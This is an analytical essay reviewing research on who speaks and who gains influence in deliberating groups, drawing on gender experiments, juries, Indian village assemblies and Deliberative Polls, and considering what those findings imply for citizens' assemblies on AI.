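If men talk more than women in a meeting, they may know more about the subject or have an unpopular view to defend. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, ran an experiment to separate these explanations from the effects of a group's gender mix and voting rule. Between 2007 and 2009 they recruited 470 people in two American towns and put them in 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned each group to have between zero and five women, and rolled dice to choose whether it would decide by majority or unanimous vote. They recruited only non-Hispanic white people, because a mix of races would have required many more groups.

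The participants knew they would later do paid work, but not what kind. First, each group had to choose the "most just" principle for redistributing its earnings, which was also meant to suit society at large. They could let everyone keep their own earnings, share everything equally, or guarantee a minimum income. The groups talked without a moderator for 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. Each person had a separate audio track, so the researchers could measure speaking time precisely.

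An equal share in a group of five is 20%. The table gives the average share per person in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 20.5% | 13.0% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 21.6% | 16.6% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 24.0% | 16.3% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 17.8% | 28.9% | 20.4% | 18.3% |

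Men had a statistically significant lead in speaking time in five of these eight conditions. Neither sex had a significant lead in the other three, which were majority rule with four women and unanimity with one or two women. In an average discussion under majority rule, a lone woman spoke for a little over three minutes, while each of the four men spoke for nearly five and a half.

Karpowitz and colleagues think unanimity helped lone women because it makes every vote essential. The group can't finish without her, so its members come to expect everyone to have a say. Under majority rule, three people can ignore the other two. By the same logic, unanimity protects a lone man, and lone men used that protection to take well over an equal share of the talking. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the benefit to lone men and to lone women. But that comparison involved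 only 35 people, and in the raw averages the men gained 10.6 percentage points and the women 4.9.

The table also suggests a simpler reading of the unanimous groups. Each woman's share there stays between 17.3% and 17.9% however many women are present, about two and a half points below an equal share. When there is one woman, the four men split the two and a half points she falls short, so each man's share is only slightly larger than hers. When there are four women, the one man gets all ten points the women fall short. The gap between a man's share and a woman's can therefore grow from 2.6 points to 11.1 without any woman behaving differently.

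The clearest benefit of unanimity is therefore the rise from 13.0% to 17.9% for lone women. With two women in the group, the rules differed by only one percentage point. Only nine majority-rule groups had a lone woman, and the researchers adjusted for one outlier among them, though their main result held without the adjustment.

The experiment is more convincing on why women spoke less. They spoke less whether or not most of the group shared their preference, so they weren't just keeping quiet because someone else had made their point. Differences in how egalitarian people were didn't explain the gap either.

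After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. People who had talked more got more votes. When women were in the minority, a woman came top or tied for top in two of the 16 majority-rule groups (13%) and four of the 16 unanimous-rule groups (25%). If sex made no difference, a woman would have done so in somewhat over a quarter of the groups under each rule. No lone woman came top under majority rule. The difference of two groups is weak evidence that the two rules had different effects.

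The recordings also let researchers check one step in expectation states theory. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant studied interruptions of women. In majority-rule groups with few women, these interruptions were negative on balance, and the interrupted women then lost influence in their own eyes and in other people's. Under unanimity rule, or in groups with many women, they were positive on balance.

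### What the groups talked about and decided

In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women’s Distinctive Voice?*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert analysed the content of the same discussions. They counted words about children, family, the poor and the needy, which they grouped as "care" issues. In national surveys, women are more likely than men to name such issues among the country's most important problems.

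Under majority rule, women used 6.3 care words per thousand when they were in the minority and 15 when they were in the majority. Women in groups that had to decide unanimously used about 11. When women were in the minority, a woman was the first to mention a care issue in 6% of majority-rule groups and 31% of unanimous ones. Women made up a little over a quarter of the members, so 31% is about what chance would give.

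Men's talk also changed with the number of women in the group. Under majority rule, 19% of men mentioned children in groups with one woman, and 62% did in groups with four.

The decisions followed a similar pattern. Under majority rule, mostly female groups set the guaranteed minimum income $3,580 higher than mostly male groups did, but there was no significant difference under unanimity. Talk can't explain all of the $3,580 difference, because a group with more women probably also has more people who favour a generous minimum, and a majority vote would reflect that even without any discussion. The researchers adjusted for the number of liberals in each group, which deals with only part of the problem.

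Comparing the two rules in groups with a similar mix of men and women is more informative. When women were in the minority, groups that had to decide unanimously set a higher minimum than majority-rule groups, but the evidence was borderline (p < 0.06 on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-tailed one). Unanimity could also raise the minimum directly, since one generous member can refuse to agree to a low figure. The experiment therefore shows that a group's composition and voting rule affected both the talk and the result, but it provides weaker evidence that the talk caused the result.

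Speaking up may not be enough to give quiet people influence. In majority-rule groups where women were in the minority, the more the women talked about care issues relative to money, the less generous the group was. The researchers did not assign topics, so the women may have argued hardest in groups where they were already losing, but talking more still didn't bring them more influence.

### Village assemblies in South India

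Laboratory groups of strangers have little at stake, but Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy (2019), in *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World*, studied meetings that matter a good deal to the people who attend. India's constitution requires villages to hold open assemblies, called gram sabhas, where residents can challenge elected officials and explain what the village needs. The researchers used language-processing software to analyze transcripts of these meetings, and measured people's ability to speak separately from their ability to be heard.

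Women were less likely than men to speak and less likely to set the agenda. When they did speak, state officials were less likely to give them a relevant answer. A log of speaking time would not show this last disadvantage, the one Sanders warned about. Women were more likely to be heard in villages where a quota had reserved the presidency for a woman.

Unlike in a mini-public, people decide for themselves whether to attend a gram sabha, and the officials in the room control things that residents want. The size of women's disadvantage in rural India is therefore a poor guide to a video discussion of chatbots. But women were also at a disadvantage among paid volunteers in two American towns, so the finding is unlikely to be peculiar to either setting.

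### Discussions by text

The best evidence against the premise comes from text chat. *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice* (Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues, 2021) analysed 275 online sessions with 1,609 participants in total, on topics such as immigration, climate change and the opioid crisis. Each session had 5 to 12 participants and a trained moderator. A proposal passed if at least 75% of the group supported it and could live with its drawbacks, a threshold close to the 80% used in Snohomish County.

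Women posted 8% fewer comments than men, but their comments were longer, and the total number of words didn't differ significantly. Having more women in a session didn't significantly change this. Participation was more equal when the moderator had a recognisably female name, but only because men wrote less.

Non-white participants wrote 17% fewer words than white participants and were less satisfied with the outcome. People over 65 wrote 24% fewer words than those under 30.

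The results don't fit very well with the idea that text removes the effects of status by hiding it. Most users appeared under their first names, which usually reveal sex but are a much poorer guide to race. If hidden traits were the reason for equality, race should have mattered less than sex, but it mattered more. Some people may carry low expectations of themselves into a discussion even when nobody can see them. Differences in typing speed, or in which sessions people attended, could also explain the racial difference. Kennedy and colleagues did not assign people to sessions at random, and about three-quarters of the participants were under 30, many of them students.

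Kennedy and colleagues think women's equal word count probably has more to do with the absence of interruptions, which are impossible in text chat. Text also removes competition for time, because eight people can type at once, while in a spoken discussion any extra minute one person takes leaves less time for everyone else.

The Stanford forums on AI fall between the two formats. Participants see and hear each other, so video keeps most of the cues that text removes. But the speaking queue should make it harder to talk over someone.

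### How far the premise holds for forums on AI

*Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation*, a 2025 conference abstract by Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone, describes an analysis of speaking, interrupting and voting in Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. The abstract focuses on whether people who were harder to recruit took part differently, and it gives no results. Kim's speaking times from the 2021 poll of young Americans come from a similar online format, but participants were not discussing AI.

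CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026), a European Commission news item about the EU-funded project EU-CIEMBLY, states that dominant communication norms often silence minority voices. In response, the project has designed three pilot assemblies and a new approach to facilitation. The item includes no speaking times, so it is evidence of what organisers of citizens' assemblies believe, not of how large the effect is.

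It is very well established that some people talk more than others in unmoderated spoken discussion, and nothing about AI as a subject suggests an exception. The fourth premise concerns how unequal talk remains under a speaking queue.

The evidence on status is strongest for sex. In spoken groups without a facilitator, men usually talk more than women, and the random assignment in Karpowitz and colleagues' experiment makes it hard to attribute this to differences in opinion. The gap varies with conditions, however, and disappeared when women held four of the five seats under majority rule, and in the total word counts of the text sessions. A mini-public that matches the population will have roughly equal numbers of men and women overall, though individual small groups may not. In the experiment, groups with two or three women under majority rule still had a gap of 5.6 to 9.2 points.

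The evidence that race and age affect who speaks most is weaker. Kennedy and colleagues found gaps, but their study used text chat and had no random assignment. Karpowitz and colleagues excluded race by design. For occupation, the classic evidence comes from mock juries in the 1950s, in which jurors with higher-status jobs spoke more.

Apparent expertise is the kind of status that matters most here, but it has the least direct evidence. According to expectation states theory, it should have the largest effect because it is most closely connected to the task. A participant who mentions that she builds AI systems for a living gives her group a far stronger clue about her knowledge than her sex or accent would. None of these studies measured whether such people talk more in a mini-public. Stanford could find out fairly easily by comparing participants' private ratings of each other's knowledge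 with its record of who spoke.

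## Juries: do talk and status move verdicts?

Unequal talk matters only if it changes what listeners think, which is the second premise. Juries are a good place to test it because a court asks up to twelve strangers to reach one decision together, normally without a facilitator. Outsiders can rarely observe real deliberations, however. After researchers taped several in a federal court in 1955, public outcry led the federal government and most states to ban the practice (Devine et al., 2001, *Jury Decision Making*). Since then, most evidence has come from mock juries, which researchers can record in full but whose verdicts have no real consequences, and from questionnaires that real jurors fill in after the verdict.

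### Who speaks, and who gets the credit

In the 1950s the Chicago Jury Project recruited people from jury rolls and had them deliberate on realistic mock cases. Fred Strodtbeck, Rita James and Charles Hawkins (1957) found that men and people in higher-status occupations spoke more. The other jurors were more likely to elect them foreman and to think well of their work as jurors. These were civil cases, but according to *Jury Research in America*, an early review, researchers who tried to repeat the finding about men and women got conflicting results when they used a criminal case.

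Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington found a similar pattern in mock juries (*Inside the Jury*, 1983). Men, middle-aged people, and those with better jobs, more schooling or higher incomes participated more. In *Representation through Participation* (2011), Cornwell and Hans summarised this work and checked whether the pattern held in actual felony cases. They used questionnaires from 2,189 jurors on 302 juries in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Each juror had rated their own participation from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal").

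Education still made a small difference. Jurors with a high school education or less rated themselves about a quarter of a point below those with postgraduate education. Men and women did not differ significantly overall, although women in Los Angeles rated themselves lower than women elsewhere. Surprisingly, Black jurors rated themselves about 0.4 points higher than white jurors, after adjustment for age and education, and 47% of Black jurors chose the top score.

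Nobody timed how long these jurors spoke, and nearly 85% of them chose one of the top three scores, so the ratings are a rough measure. Transcripts of mock juries held in Phoenix at about the same time suggest the opposite about race. *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* (Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg, 2025) matched 767 people in 147 six-person groups to their words in the transcripts. White members spoke an average of 141 more words than members of colour.

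The juries in the two studies had very different racial makeups. In the Phoenix experiment, 86% of participants were white, while most of the Black jurors in Cornwell and Hans's data served in the Bronx and Washington, where about two in five jurors were Black. Only about 14 of the 541 Black jurors came from the Phoenix area. Racial makeup can't fully explain the studies' different results, because adjusting for location did not remove the difference in the real juries, and adding a second person of colour did not close the gap in the mock juries. People may also use a seven-point scale differently, so the transcripts deserve more weight as evidence of floor share.

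Erin York and Benjamin Cornwell (2006) came closer to measuring influence by asking real jurors who had been influential. According to a summary by Karpowitz and colleagues in the appendix to a later jury study, jurors were far more likely to name upper-class members, and lower-class jurors were especially likely to do so. But jurors may simply have named whoever talked most or had the most impressive job. The same appendix cites a 1981 study by Margaret Lee and Richard Ofshe, in which people more often credited the quality of the argument when the speaker had a high-status occupation. If listeners mistake a speaker's status for the quality of the argument, asking them who persuaded them and why won't show which one did.

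### The same words from a man and a woman

Salerno and Peter-Hagene (2015) avoided this problem in *One angry woman* by holding the argument constant. Their participants believed they were discussing a murder case online with five other mock jurors, but the researchers had scripted all five. Four agreed with the participant's verdict and one, the holdout, disagreed. The holdout had either a man's or a woman's name and wrote in an angry tone, a fearful tone or neither.

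Holdouts who wrote calmly or fearfully had no effect. Participants became less confident in their own verdict when an angry holdout had a man's name, but more confident when the same comments appeared under a woman's name.

This is about as direct a test of the second premise as anyone has run with jurors, and it supports the premise, within limits. The researchers measured confidence, which can fall a good deal before anyone changes a vote. A calm man also had no more influence than a calm woman, so a man's name alone did not add influence. *Women and African Americans are less influential when they express anger* (Jay, Salerno and Peter-Hagene, 2017), a follow-up using the same kind of scripted jury, extended the finding to race.

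Sanders complained that deliberation treats anger as out of place. These experiments suggest that anger counts against only some speakers. This matters for deliberation about AI because a representative group will include people who are angry about AI, such as a translator who has lost her clients.

In E. Paul Torrance's 1954 study of American bomber crews, pilots influenced the crew's decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. This held even when the pilot was wrong and when the task had little to do with flying. Jury experiments can't show that high-status people win arguments when they are wrong, because there is usually no agreed right answer. The effect is probably weaker among strangers, since a military crew has formal ranks and habits of obedience that a jury lacks. But the study shows that deference can carry over from a subject the speaker knows to one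 he doesn't.

### Dissenters of colour

*The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on status and jury decisions. Its data come from the same project as the transcripts, in which an earlier team randomly assigned 2,694 people to 449 mock juries in Phoenix. Each six-person jury heard about a company already found liable for an injury, such as a circus whose drunk security guard shot a customer in the arm. The jurors had to agree unanimously on how severely to punish the company, from 0 to 8, and on a sum in punitive damages, discussing one question at a time.

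People of colour initially wanted heavier punishment, by about $2 million on average. If they influenced others, juries with more of them should have become harsher. Between the two rounds, jurors of every background privately wanted harsher punishment when they sat with more people of colour. However, the verdicts hardly differed. Racial composition made a significant difference to only one of four sets of verdicts, the severity ratings juries gave in their second round.

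Karpowitz and colleagues traced much of this to dissenters. They took jurors of colour whose starting opinion was at least 1.5 points from the average of the others on their jury, and compared them with white jurors on all-white juries who were equally far out. Dissenters usually end up further from the verdict than other jurors do. For dissenters of colour this shortfall was about 50% larger than for comparable white dissenters, according to the researchers' summary for The Journal of Politics, *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*

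The transcripts give some idea of how this happened. Elder and colleagues counted how often other members mentioned each person's preferred punishment. When a person of colour agreed with the group, the others mentioned her preference about as often as a white member's. When her preference was far from the group's median, they mentioned it less, but they mentioned white members' preferences often regardless of how far those were from the median.

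This still does not show that people of colour had less influence than their reasons warranted. Nobody can randomly assign a juror's race, and the speakers did not use the same words. People of colour talked more about suffering and fairness, and white jurors more about legal terms such as "reckless disregard". The results would be the same if listeners found the legal arguments stronger regardless of who made them. Whether they should have found them stronger is Young's question again. White dissenters were also the same race as everyone else on their jury, so being the only juror of a different race may have reduced the influence of dissenters of colour as much as any difference in status.

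Kim, Yang and Kim (2024) reproduced the main results and found no coding errors. When they compared Black jurors with everyone else, instead of people of colour with white people, the effect on private opinions was no longer significant. Only 3% of the participants were Black, so that test had little chance of detecting an effect.

An earlier experiment suggests that a juror may influence others without saying much. *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) compared all-white juries with juries of four white and two Black members. The mixed juries exchanged a wider range of information, and their white members were more inclined to think the defendant innocent.

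### The pull of the first majority

The strongest reason to doubt that one forceful juror often changes a verdict is that the side with a majority on the first ballot usually wins. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel used interviews with former jurors to reconstruct the first ballots of real criminal juries. They reported in *The American Jury* (1966) that the side with the initial majority won about nine times in ten. A lone holdout who persuades all the other jurors, as in the film *12 Angry Men*, is very rare.

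The Phoenix data show the same pull on a scale with more than two options. When a jury rated severity, its verdict followed the median of the ratings its six jurors had privately written down beforehand almost one for one (a coefficient of 0.93). Karpowitz and colleagues report in their appendix that the coefficient was only 0.37 when juries began by setting a dollar amount. Some of the drop occurs because dollar preferences are noisier, but starting opinions plausibly also constrain a group less when the answer can be almost anything.

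Jurors do change their minds during deliberation. *Racial Interactions*, a thesis on juror bias, cites a survey covering 172 civil trials in which almost 40% of jurors said their preferred verdict had changed. Most jurors who switch presumably join a majority that would have won anyway. Garvey, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2004) found something like this in *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials*, a study of 3,000 jurors. In some drug cases in Washington, Black and white jurors voted differently on the first ballot but not on the last.

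A majority can prevail because the evidence supports it. Garvey and colleagues also found that jurors were more likely to vote guilty on the first ballot when the evidence was stronger. If ten jurors have found the evidence convincing, it may be strong enough to persuade the other two.

The nine-in-ten figure also doesn't rule out two ways a dominant speaker could affect the verdict. One is by swaying jurors before the first ballot, which may come after they have started talking. Cornwell and Hans's jurors placed it, on average, "early on during deliberations", which is later than the first ten minutes. By then, someone may have framed the case for everybody, and the ballot result would still be recorded as the majority's own opinion.

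A dominant speaker's other chance to change the verdict comes when the jury starts out closely split. Suppose that each of twelve jurors independently leans toward conviction with the same probability. If that probability is 90%, only about 0.4% of juries will start within one vote of an even split. At 70% the figure is 27%, and at 50% it is 61%. A speaker who can win over one or two people therefore has almost no power over the verdict in an easy case but quite a lot in a hard one. Real jurors aren't independent, since they have all watched the same trial, but close splits are still more common in hard cases. The questions a developer chooses to put to the public are more likely to be hard ones.

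The jury evidence supports the second premise better for what individuals think than for what groups decide. A man's anger shook people's confidence, and people of colour changed private opinions, but in neither case did a dominant person overturn a clear majority.

### Forepersons, early votes and unanimity

Three features of jury procedure affect how easily one member can dominate, and the first is the choice of foreperson. The foreperson is the first juror to gain any formal power, and jurors often choose one within minutes of sitting down. *Jury Forepersons* (2019) reports that in one early count, 14 of 155 forepersons were women, when 46% would have been expected by chance. Almost twenty years later, 71% of the 179 forepersons in another study were men. Jurors tend to choose someone who sits at the end of the table, speaks early or is the first to mention that they need a foreperson.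 *University Study Examines How Racial Bias Seeps Into Jury Deliberations* (2015), in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, describes 100 mock trials in which white men were the most likely to be elected foreperson and more likely than others to argue forcefully. Forepersons also tend to be better educated, according to a review in The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants.

A calculation from Elder and colleagues' estimates suggests that forepersons in the Phoenix juries spoke roughly four times as many words as comparable members. Some of that talk was administrative, such as reading out the facts of the case, and talkative people were probably more likely to become forepersons. Still, a slight early advantage, such as a seat at the end of the table, can help someone become foreperson, and the foreperson can then open the discussion, call votes and sum up. In the transcripts,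 forepersons did not mention white members' preferences significantly more often than those of members of colour. They therefore seem more likely to gain influence through how much they talk, and when, than through whose preferences they mention.

Timing matters most for the first vote. Hastie and colleagues distinguished juries that review the evidence before voting from juries that vote early and often, whose members face more pressure to join the majority. After an early show of hands, everyone knows who is outnumbered, and jurors have publicly committed to opinions they have barely examined. If the foreperson goes round the table, the last juror to answer has heard all the others, so a confident person who speaks first has an advantage.

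An early vote can also work against dominance, because it records what people thought before others could influence them. A secret early ballot would keep this benefit and remove much of the pressure. Karpowitz and colleagues, whose jurors all wrote down a preference before deliberating, describe the findings on whether straw polls change verdicts as inconsistent and dependent on circumstances.

A unanimity rule gives every juror a veto. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington compared mock juries that had to be unanimous with juries that needed only ten or eight votes out of twelve. Under the looser rules, juries voted sooner, finished faster and heard less from small factions. This fits the five-person experiment on gender, where a unanimity rule gave lone women a larger share of the speaking time.

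But the Phoenix juries also had to be unanimous, and dissenters of colour still spoke less and had less effect on the verdict. A veto helps only people who are willing to use it. A juror who expects the others to be annoyed with her may give way when they want to finish, and the verdict will still be unanimous. The same veto can help a dominant member, who may be happy to hold out until the rest make concessions. A holdout can bargain over a sum of money or the wording of a rule, but on a yes-or-no verdict he can only hang the jury.

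Earlier mock-jury research had found that members of larger factions each say less, because there are more people to make their case. Cornwell and Hans also suggest that high-status members may then do most of the arguing for their side. In a majority of ten, two people could do all the talking, and the group would never hear the other eight members' reasons. This would rarely change the verdict, but it could easily change the reasons the group gives for it.

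### From the jury room to an assembly on AI

Like a jury, a citizens' assembly that drafts rules for AI must produce one result that most of its members can accept by a deadline. The final ballot in Snohomish was secret, but everyone could already see which ideas were popular from the comments on the classroom walls. In any assembly, a show of hands along the way will add the pressure of an early open vote.

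The main difference between juries and assemblies is the kind of question they decide. Jurors mostly decide what happened, and a lone dissenter on a question of fact has reason to doubt herself. If the other eleven remember the witness saying "blue", she probably misheard. An assembly member who is alone in thinking that chatbots shouldn't flirt with users has much less reason to defer, because the number of people who disagree with her is poor evidence about her values. A shift toward the majority that would be sensible in a jury is therefore more suspect in an assembly. Judges also tell jurors what to consider and what standard of proof to use. An assembly on AI has a briefing and a facilitator, but no one can tell its members how much weight to give privacy.

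An assembly also has more than two possible answers, because members can add an exception, soften "must" to "should" or leave a topic out. That makes Kalven and Zeisel's nine-in-ten figure less reassuring, since it comes from verdicts of guilty or not guilty. The punitive damages juries are a better guide because they had to turn a moral judgement into a number on an open-ended scale. About 60% of those groups settled on the option that members had mentioned most often, and 80% came within one point of it on the severity scale. Elder and colleagues can't say how much of this is cause and effect, because a group will keep mentioning an option it is about to choose. But people who never name their preferred option make it hard for anyone to choose it, and members of colour mentioned specific options less often than white members did.

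Even this comparison is limited, because the Phoenix jurors typically deliberated for 27 minutes in total, while the Snohomish members spent about 40 hours on their task over three weekends. The extra time could help shy members gain confidence and make the group less tolerant of domineering ones, but it could also make reputations harder to change. We can't tell from jury research which effect is stronger.

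The voting threshold changes who can block a result. With 29 members and an 80% rule, a proposal needs 24 votes, so blocking it takes six dissenters rather than one. If each member independently had an 80% chance of backing a proposal, it would fall exactly one vote short about 18% of the time, so near misses like the Snohomish proposal on replacing staff need not be rare.

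## Deliberative Polls: does group opinion move toward the advantaged?

The third premise is that dominant speakers shift the collective result by influencing individuals. Deliberative Polls are well suited to testing this because participants talk in many small groups but give their opinions privately, before and after the discussion. Researchers can check whether each group's average opinion moved toward the initial opinions of its men, graduates or better-paid members.

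### Twenty-one polls

*Deliberative Distortions* reports the largest test, which covers 21 polls held from 1994 to 2009. Eleven were in the United States and five in Britain, and the subjects included crime, the monarchy and electricity supply. The 5,736 participants formed 372 groups. (A table in the manuscript adds up to slightly more, 6,084 people and 397 groups.) Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs. For each pair, Luskin and colleagues calculated the domination index, which is positive when a group's average opinion moves toward the starting opinion of its advantaged members.

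| Advantaged members | Pairs that moved toward them | Average index (0–1 scale) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 46.4% | +0.008 | 0.004 |
| Above-median education | 44.7% | −0.013 | 0.005 |
| Above-median income | 48.5% | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| All three | 46.6% | −0.015 | 0.007 |

Slightly fewer than half the pairs moved toward the advantaged, whichever definition the researchers used. Pairs with no change count as not moving toward them, which may partly explain why the share is below half. The average shifts are tiny. A group of 20 would score −0.015 if three members each moved a tenth of the scale away from the advantaged and nobody else moved.

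People did change their answers, by 0.203 on average, and group averages changed by 0.092. But the groups' moves toward the advantaged and away from them cancelled out.

Luskin and colleagues also measured how far each side of a group moved toward the other. Men moved 0.033 toward women, and women moved 0.027 toward men. If anything, the better educated moved further toward the less educated (0.057) than the less educated moved toward them (0.023).

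Some of this convergence is probably due to measurement error. The researchers used the starting answers both to decide which side was higher and to measure how far it moved. Someone who carelessly ticks too high a number the first time will tend to tick a lower one the second time, so the two sides will seem to approach each other even if the discussion changed nobody's mind. But carelessness should affect both halves of a group about equally, so it doesn't easily explain why the better educated moved more than twice as far.

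The figures for people with all three advantages are inconsistent. Everyone else, about four-fifths of the participants, reportedly moved 0.066 toward the advantaged group, which moved 0.031 toward everyone else. Together, these shifts should have moved the overall average toward the advantaged group, but the reported average moved slightly away from it. One of the numbers is probably an error, so the other three rows of the table are more trustworthy.

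### Did people weigh the merits?

Luskin and colleagues take these results as evidence that participants mostly weighed the merits rather than yielding to social pressure. They argue that social pressure should also have made groups converge on one opinion and become more extreme.

The groups neither converged in opinion nor moved toward the extremes to any great degree. The spread of opinion within groups shrank in 59.5% of pairs, but by only 0.013 on average. Groups moved toward the nearer extreme in 45.4% of pairs.

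The inference still depends on their guess about how often honest weighing of the arguments would favour the advantaged. Even if pressure was weak, it doesn't follow that arguments changed people's opinions, as one of the 21 polls illustrates. Europolis brought people from all 27 member states of the European Union to Brussels in May 2009. Compared with a control group, participants became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable to the EU. A separate analysis tested five possible explanations for these changes, including greater knowledge, the quality of the discussion and pressure to conform within small groups, but none was satisfactory.

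Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, found some evidence that the merits of arguments influenced opinion. Participants changed their opinions more often when speakers used rational justification. But working-class members were less likely to make contributions that coders scored as high quality. Together, these findings suggest that class could affect influence even if everyone responds only to arguments, because middle-class members may persuade more people by offering more well-justified arguments, without pressuring anyone.

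Fishkin created the Deliberative Poll, and his stake in it matters here too. His team published its measures and a long table of results, including some unfavourable ones, but its interpretation favours his method. Gerber and colleagues, who work at Swiss and German universities, reached more mixed conclusions.

### How unequal influence could leave a small index

The domination index can be close to zero even when influence is quite unequal, because the two halves of a group often start close together. Take a group in which half the members are men who start at an average of 0.60, and half are women who start at 0.50. The overall average is 0.55. Suppose that each man's opinion carries twice as much weight as each woman's. The weighted average is then

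(2 × 0.60 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.567

If everyone moves halfway toward that figure, the group ends at about 0.558 and the index is +0.008, the same as the average Luskin and colleagues found for men. In the actual polls, groups converged much less than halfway, so an inequality of this size would be even harder to detect.

The polls therefore give better evidence about the third premise than about the second. An error of 0.008 is probably acceptable to a developer who wants to know what the group thinks, but the index provides very little evidence about whether the others took a woman as seriously as they took the men.

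### Unequal talk in Shaping Our Future

Unlike *Deliberative Distortions*, Kim's study of Shaping Our Future, the 2021 online poll of young Americans, linked opinions to records of who spoke. The 664 participants discussed electoral reform in 60 groups on the first day, and climate and economic policy in 56 groups on the second.

Men spoke for 34% longer than others on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants spoke for 22% longer than people of colour on the first day and 27% longer on the second. The average participant spoke for about three and a half minutes on the first day, but the most talkative spoke for almost 18. Of 589 people, 61 never spoke that day. People with less education than a typical university student had nearly four times the odds of staying silent.

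These gaps are less certain than they look. Kim analysed seconds of speech with a Poisson model, which is designed for counts of separate events and assumes that the variance equals the mean. With a mean of 208 seconds, the standard deviation should be about 14, but it was 203. The model treats each second as independent, although someone who has talked for ten seconds will probably keep talking, so it greatly understates the uncertainty. Kim's 95% interval for men's lead on the first day runs from 33% to 36%. A rough correction widens it to about 15% to 55%.

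Men probably did talk more, since they also took more turns, and the model is less unsuitable for turns than for speaking time. But sex, race and education together explained only 2% or 3% of the variation in speaking time. Among people who spoke on the second day, the less educated talked for 26% longer than those studying for a bachelor's degree.

Kim then checked which way each group's opinion moved, using eleven definitions of advantage. Depending on the definition, between 48% and 58% of group-proposal pairs moved toward the advantaged. Kim treats this as about half, in line with the earlier polls, but ten of the eleven figures are above 50%, while all four of Luskin and colleagues' are below. For men the figure was 55.4%, or 248 of 448 pairs. If every pair were independent, a result that far from half would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But the pairs aren't independent,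 because each group discussed several proposals, and testing eleven overlapping definitions makes it more likely that at least one would show such a result by chance. The result is a weak hint of movement toward men's views.

For each of eight proposals, Kim also tested whether the most vocal quarter of a group drew the rest toward its starting opinions, and found no consistent effect. Participants moved toward the vocal members on ranked-choice voting, but away from them on letting vulnerable communities set the priorities of a proposed climate corps. The relationship was not statistically significant on the other six proposals. Less educated participants seemed more inclined to conform on a regional minimum wage and a wealth tax, but less inclined to conform on funding for the climate corps.

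This test has two weaknesses. Kim's definition of "vocal" combined how much people said with how formally they said it, although the two were almost unrelated. The model also allowed the influence of vocal members to vary by sex, race and education, so its main estimate describes only the baseline group, participants who were neither male nor white and were studying for a bachelor's degree. An average effect across all participants would have been more useful.

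The participants came mostly from 35 colleges and universities and were not selected to represent young Americans in general. About three-quarters were studying for a bachelor's degree or had gone further, so differences in education were smaller than in a national sample.

### Talkative people in earlier polls

Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, analysed five American polls with 1,474 participants in 99 groups. One poll was held in person and the other four by voice-only calls. Siu found no significant difference between men and women in minutes, words or statements. In discussions of health care and education, participants who weren't white spoke for an average of 20 minutes each, compared with 13 for white participants. Trained human moderators ran these groups and encouraged everyone to speak, while software moderated Shaping Our Future, which may explain some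 of the difference between their results.

On average, 51.5% of groups moved toward the opinions of men, 54.2% toward those of people with a degree, 52.6% toward those of people with higher incomes and 48.4% toward those of white participants. The five polls appear to be among the 21 in *Deliberative Distortions*, so these results don't independently confirm that paper's findings.

Siu also tested whether people who talked more had more influence, whatever their status, and found no significant effect. The essay's conclusion that privilege had "no effect on influence" is too strong. Siu explains in an endnote that the test used only two of the five polls, because the transcripts of the others didn't identify the speakers. With so little data, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

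More surprisingly, groups with more highly educated members gave fewer reasons for their opinions, and so did groups with more white members. Siu suggests that people with high social standing may feel less need to justify themselves, and notes that the most powerful person in a meeting often speaks least. The comparison was between groups, so it can't show which members gave fewer reasons. But if Siu is right, neither speaking time nor a count of reasons will reliably identify the most influential person in a discussion.

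### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

How far the effects of dominant speakers cancel out depends on the number of groups and on whether the speakers pull the same way. Suppose that a dominant speaker shifts each group's average by 0.10 in a random direction. When organisers average the groups, the typical error in the overall result is

0.10 / √(number of groups)

If dominant speakers also tend to share a point of view, and this moves every group a further 0.03 in the same direction, averaging across groups does not reduce that further shift.

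| Number of groups | Typical random error | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 0.030 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.03 |

Beyond about 11 groups, the shared bias is the larger problem. The American part of Meta's 2023 forum, with an estimated 40 to 50 groups, had good protection against individual eccentrics but no protection against a bias shared by the influential people in most groups. Recruiting more participants would make the result look more precise without making it less biased.

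The 21 polls provide some evidence against a shared bias this large. The 95% interval for the average pull toward men runs from about zero to 0.016. For income it runs from −0.010 to +0.010, and for education it lies entirely below zero. These intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because they don't seem to allow for a group behaving the same way on all its issues. Still, an average pull of 0.03 toward men, people with higher incomes or the more educated looks unlikely, if an honest weighing of the merits would have produced no pull.

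An average over many polls can still hide a bias in one of them. In one of Siu's five polls, 71.4% of groups moved toward the opinions of the highly educated, while in another only 44.8% did. With about 20 groups per poll, chance could produce a figure as high as 71.4%, especially since Siu calculated 20 such figures. But the highly educated may have had a real advantage on that subject and none on the others. The average over unrelated polls on crime and the monarchy is therefore only a rough guide for a company that runs one forum on one subject.

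None of the 21 polls dealt with AI, either. On that subject, influence may follow technical expertise, which the index's categories largely miss.

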